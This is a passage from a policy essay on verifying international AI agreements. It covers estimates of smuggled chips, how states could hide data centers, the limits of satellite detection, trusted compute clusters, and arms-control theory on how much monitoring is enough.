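Nobody has measured how often a state could find a rival's hidden data centers, but evidence on chip smuggling suggests that B should not be too confident of finding them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one NVIDIA H100.) The median is about a third of all the computing power in China. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, so nobody has publicly traced most of the chips in the median estimate.

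Suppose China joined an agreement and declared 600,000 smuggled chips. An American Verifier could not tell from these estimates whether the declaration was complete or left out several hundred thousand.

Trade records can reveal a discrepancy without showing where the chips are. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Physical checks can also fail. Choudhury (2026), in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*, describes an indictment that accuses three people at the server maker Super Micro Computer of diverting at least $2.5 billion worth of servers to China and using fake equipment to mislead an American inspector. If the charge is true, inspectors who count boxes in a warehouse also need to test that the boxes contain working chips.

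None of this proves that China has a secret state project. Smugglers were evading American export controls, and the buyers may be running the chips in ordinary commercial data centers. But a government that wanted to hide chips would already have a large stock that its rival had never located.

A Chinese Verifier would have a similar problem with the United States. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch AI's data to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covers only 15% of the chips.

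Satellites are good at finding large data centers. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that stands out on a building of only 2,000 square meters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container.

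These results are for facilities that nobody was trying to hide. If a state conceals a site, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think B can rule out 10,000 to 100,000 hidden chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. B might look for the power supply instead, but Scher and Thiergart note that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply. A state could generate that much without drawing on the public grid.

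The seabed is a less practical place to hide chips than it sounds. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, found that power and cooling for 100,000 chips there would be manageable, but that technicians could not easily reach the cables and connectors that need constant attention. Construction would also require submarine-grade steelwork and some of the few ships that can lay power cables, which B could watch. They consider underground or disguised sites on land more likely.

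How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit in the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals with strict training limits between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long hidden H100s would take to reach them at 40% of their full speed.

| Training limit, in operations | 10,000 hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 29 days | 3 days |
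| 10²⁷ | 8 years | 9.5 months |

Under the loosest limit, B could miss a site with 10,000 chips for quite a while before the site could break the agreement, but under the strictest limit this would take less than a week. The cluster would not detect the violation even if it checked every declared job perfectly.

B can at least stop the hidden stock of chips from growing by tracking new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking every new chip is feasible because almost all advanced chips pass through a handful of companies, including the manufacturer TSMC and three makers of high-bandwidth memory. Chips hidden before the agreement would then gradually wear out and fall behind newer ones. Where hidden chips are the weakest point in verification, chip tracking is therefore a better first purchase than a trusted cluster.

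### Four agreements, four answers

The same cluster can be unnecessary under one agreement and valuable under another. These are rough judgments about four cases:

| Agreement | Stakes | Likelihood of tampering | Tolerable error | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator checks a domestic company | Public safety and fair competition | Low | Moderate, since the regulator can investigate further | Months |
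| Allies check each other's companies | Common safety standards and market share | Low to moderate, mostly by companies acting alone | Several percent of the work | Months |
| Rivals require safety tests before release | A dangerous model in wide use | High, with state help | Small for which model A released, larger for total computing | Days or weeks before release |
| Rivals halt frontier training | A decisive strategic lead, or a catastrophe | Very high | Very small, for chips anywhere | Less time than a secret run needs |

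A domestic regulator rarely needs a trusted cluster. Suppose a company would gain $200 million by skipping a safety test and lose $2 billion in fines and contracts if the regulator found out. A 10% chance of detection would be enough to offset the gain, and ordinary inspections can probably provide that. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who work alongside a company's staff, question them about their work and use AI agents to search its records. Confidential computing and legal penalties may be enough to keep the company's trade secrets from competitors.

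**Allies** can make up for their weaker legal powers by asking each other for help. Baker and colleagues suggest that a host government should report violations on its territory, so that failing to report them would count against it. A government that values the alliance has a lot to lose by covering for one company, which makes L large. Existing chip security features and occasional joint inspections would probably deter most cheating. If allies wanted a shared facility for testing each other's models, they could leave out the chip dissection and much of the shielding.

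**Rivals who agree on safety tests** have the best reason to buy a trusted cluster, because tampering is likely and the cluster checks exactly what the agreement covers. If the rule applies only to models that A offers to the public, hidden data centers also matter much less, because A can't serve millions of customers in secret. Baker and colleagues note that a Verifier can skip or simplify some subgoals when it checks a narrower claim. B's agents could buy answers as ordinary customers and later ask A to show that those answers came from the tested model.

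In the invented example, the cluster would raise detection from 10% to 40% if the hidden route remained, and to 95% if it were removed. But a rule that also covered models for internal use would bring the hidden route back. The cluster's value therefore depends partly on how the two sides write the rule, and a narrow rule may be worth more than a broad one if B can check only the narrow one.

**A halt to frontier training** has the highest stakes, but B shouldn't buy the cluster first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt, introduced in stages, that would last until developers can build superintelligence safely. In response to the objection that states would simply run covert projects, MIRI has pointed to chip tracking, supplier audits, satellite and power analysis, inspections and whistleblowers. Most of these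 are ways of finding chips, which fits the weakest-route rule.

Inspectors can switch off chips that B has already found and check that they stay off, which is a cheap alternative to re-running the work. But A then loses everything else those chips could do, such as answering users with existing models. A $9 billion data center that lasts five years costs A $1.8 billion for each year it stands idle. A trusted cluster costs about $100 million a year, so it would be worthwhile if it let A keep even 7% of the data center running. That gives A a reason to share the cost. Simple limits on the connections between groups of chips might also allow work like answering users while making large training runs impractical, and B should compare this option with a trusted cluster before paying for one.

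Speed matters more here than in the other cases. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls for verification that gives warning before a state gains a meaningful advantage. A check that would find a forbidden training run three months later might still deter A, but if A goes ahead anyway, the check comes too late to stop the run.

### Would distrustful states agree to build it?

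The main objection to a trusted cluster is that states that trust each other don't need one, while states that don't may refuse to let the other side's machines near their secrets. Past arms control efforts have faced the same problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the tradeoff between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. If no level of openness can prove compliance without giving the other side a military advantage, the states cannot reach a deal.

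Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other states, which contributed to the war in 2003. The parties to an AI agreement could repeat this mistake if they treat every refusal of an inspection as a sign of guilt.

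Coe and Vaynman also work out how much monitoring a deal needs. In simplified notation, and leaving out their discount for future payoffs, A complies if

[ s + t · (1 − s) ] · V ≥ s · D − k.

s is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, and t is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. V is the benefit that A would lose if the deal ended, D is the advantage from success, and k is the cost of trying. With invented values of V = 50, D = 400 and k = 5, B needs t to be at least 67% when s is 10%, but only 26% when s is 5%. B therefore needs much better monitoring for violations that A can complete quickly. The calculation also assumes that B always notices once A succeeds. That is reasonable for a new missile force but doubtful for an AI model that A keeps secret, so B may need even better monitoring for AI.

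In the model, a mutually acceptable deal always exists if monitoring reveals nothing of military value, however tempting it is to cheat. For B, making inspections less revealing can therefore be as useful as making them more accurate. Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in the Cold War. Most agreements covered weapons that each side could count from outside, and the superpowers accepted inspections in the rare cases where they considered the risk of exposure mild.

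A trusted cluster is meant to create such a case for AI, because the output limit and A's own guards spare A from relying on B's promise to ignore what it sees. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) asks for something very similar, which he calls filterability: the inspected side should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. He adds that nobody knows whether this can work against a state.

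The cluster also can't hide everything. To check A's records, B needs to know where A's chips are and roughly how much computing they do. Daley warns that the same data centers may serve companies, intelligence agencies and the military, so monitoring could show how quickly a state can mobilize computing power. Even a series of short reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. A fixed schedule for checks would conceal some of this. Leaving military sites out of the agreement would conceal more, but it would give A an obvious place to cheat.

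Better analysis makes the problem worse because B could combine harmless-looking reports with satellite images and hiring data. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that, in general, better monitoring technology does not always make arms control easier. A also has to consider what B's future AI systems might infer from reports that B stores today.

These replies make the objection less serious for a cluster with divided guarding than for a facility whose chips both sides have to trust. They do not help if one side doesn't want a deal. Daley points out that a state that expects a lasting advantage from winning the AI race has no reason to give its rival warning. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to an agreement before its enforcement matters. But hostility alone does not rule out a deal, since an analysis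 in War on the Rocks concludes that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones.

Two governments that both want an agreement can still disagree about how much verification is enough. In early 1963, Daley recalls, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from seismology. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Coe and Vaynman list Allan Krass, who wrote *Verification: How Much Is Enough?* (1985), among the scholars who saw domestic politics as the biggest obstacle to arms control.

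Under the deterrence test, B has enough verification when A no longer gains from cheating. Politicians may demand more. Baker and colleagues mention that a Verifier might accept 90% confidence, but an opponent of the agreement can always describe a way of cheating that falls within the other 10%. If that opponent's vote is necessary, B may need a cluster to get the agreement approved even though a cheaper method would deter A. Daley fears a spiral in which each demand for more certainty requires more access, which makes the other side more afraid of spying and less willing to share data. It would help to agree before the checks begin on numbers such as how large a violation B must be able to detect and how quickly.

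### Build early or wait

A and B may not want an agreement until something frightens them. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001 as threats that led to fairly quick international cooperation. A first trusted cluster would probably take three to six years, so governments that start only after a crisis might have to rely on weaker checks during the years when they most need good ones.

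Suppose, again with invented numbers, that spending $50 million now on a prototype and attack tests would make verification available three years sooner after an agreement. If the chance of such an agreement is 10%, the spending is worthwhile when those three years are worth more than $500 million. Building a complete cluster now would cost about $500 million and might save two further years, which at the same odds would have to be worth more than $5 billion. The chips would also age unused, and duplicate checking or zero-knowledge proofs might replace part of the design in the meantime.

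A trusted cluster becomes less useful the longer it is delayed, because the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model is falling. If it halved every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,000 in five years, well below the size that satellites find reliably. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement can hold back a given capability forever, and expect verification to be useful mainly at the frontier while societies prepare defenses. If the cluster is built too late, developing a dangerous model in secret may already be so easy that the cluster makes little difference.

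For now, it makes sense for the two sides to pay for what most later designs would need. Network taps are useful for a trusted cluster, duplicate checking and zero-knowledge proofs. Duplicate checking also needs a guarded room, so experiments with shielding and output limits would still be useful if B later chose that method. The two sides can buy the AI chips last.

The rivals could also start recording work before they have a cluster to check the records. If A's data centers produce commitments in 2027 and A keeps the files, a cluster built in 2030 can still test that work. Nobody can create reliable commitments afterward for work that went unrecorded. Recording early might deter A from cheating in the meantime, provided A believed that B would eventually build the cluster, but it would not give early warning.

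Rivals can begin the testing without a treaty. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is moving too fast for that schedule, so he suggests short rounds of tests that each country could begin separately. A pilot among allies would be a good start, since allies can let each other's experts attack a prototype and publish the flaws they find without exposing secrets to a rival.
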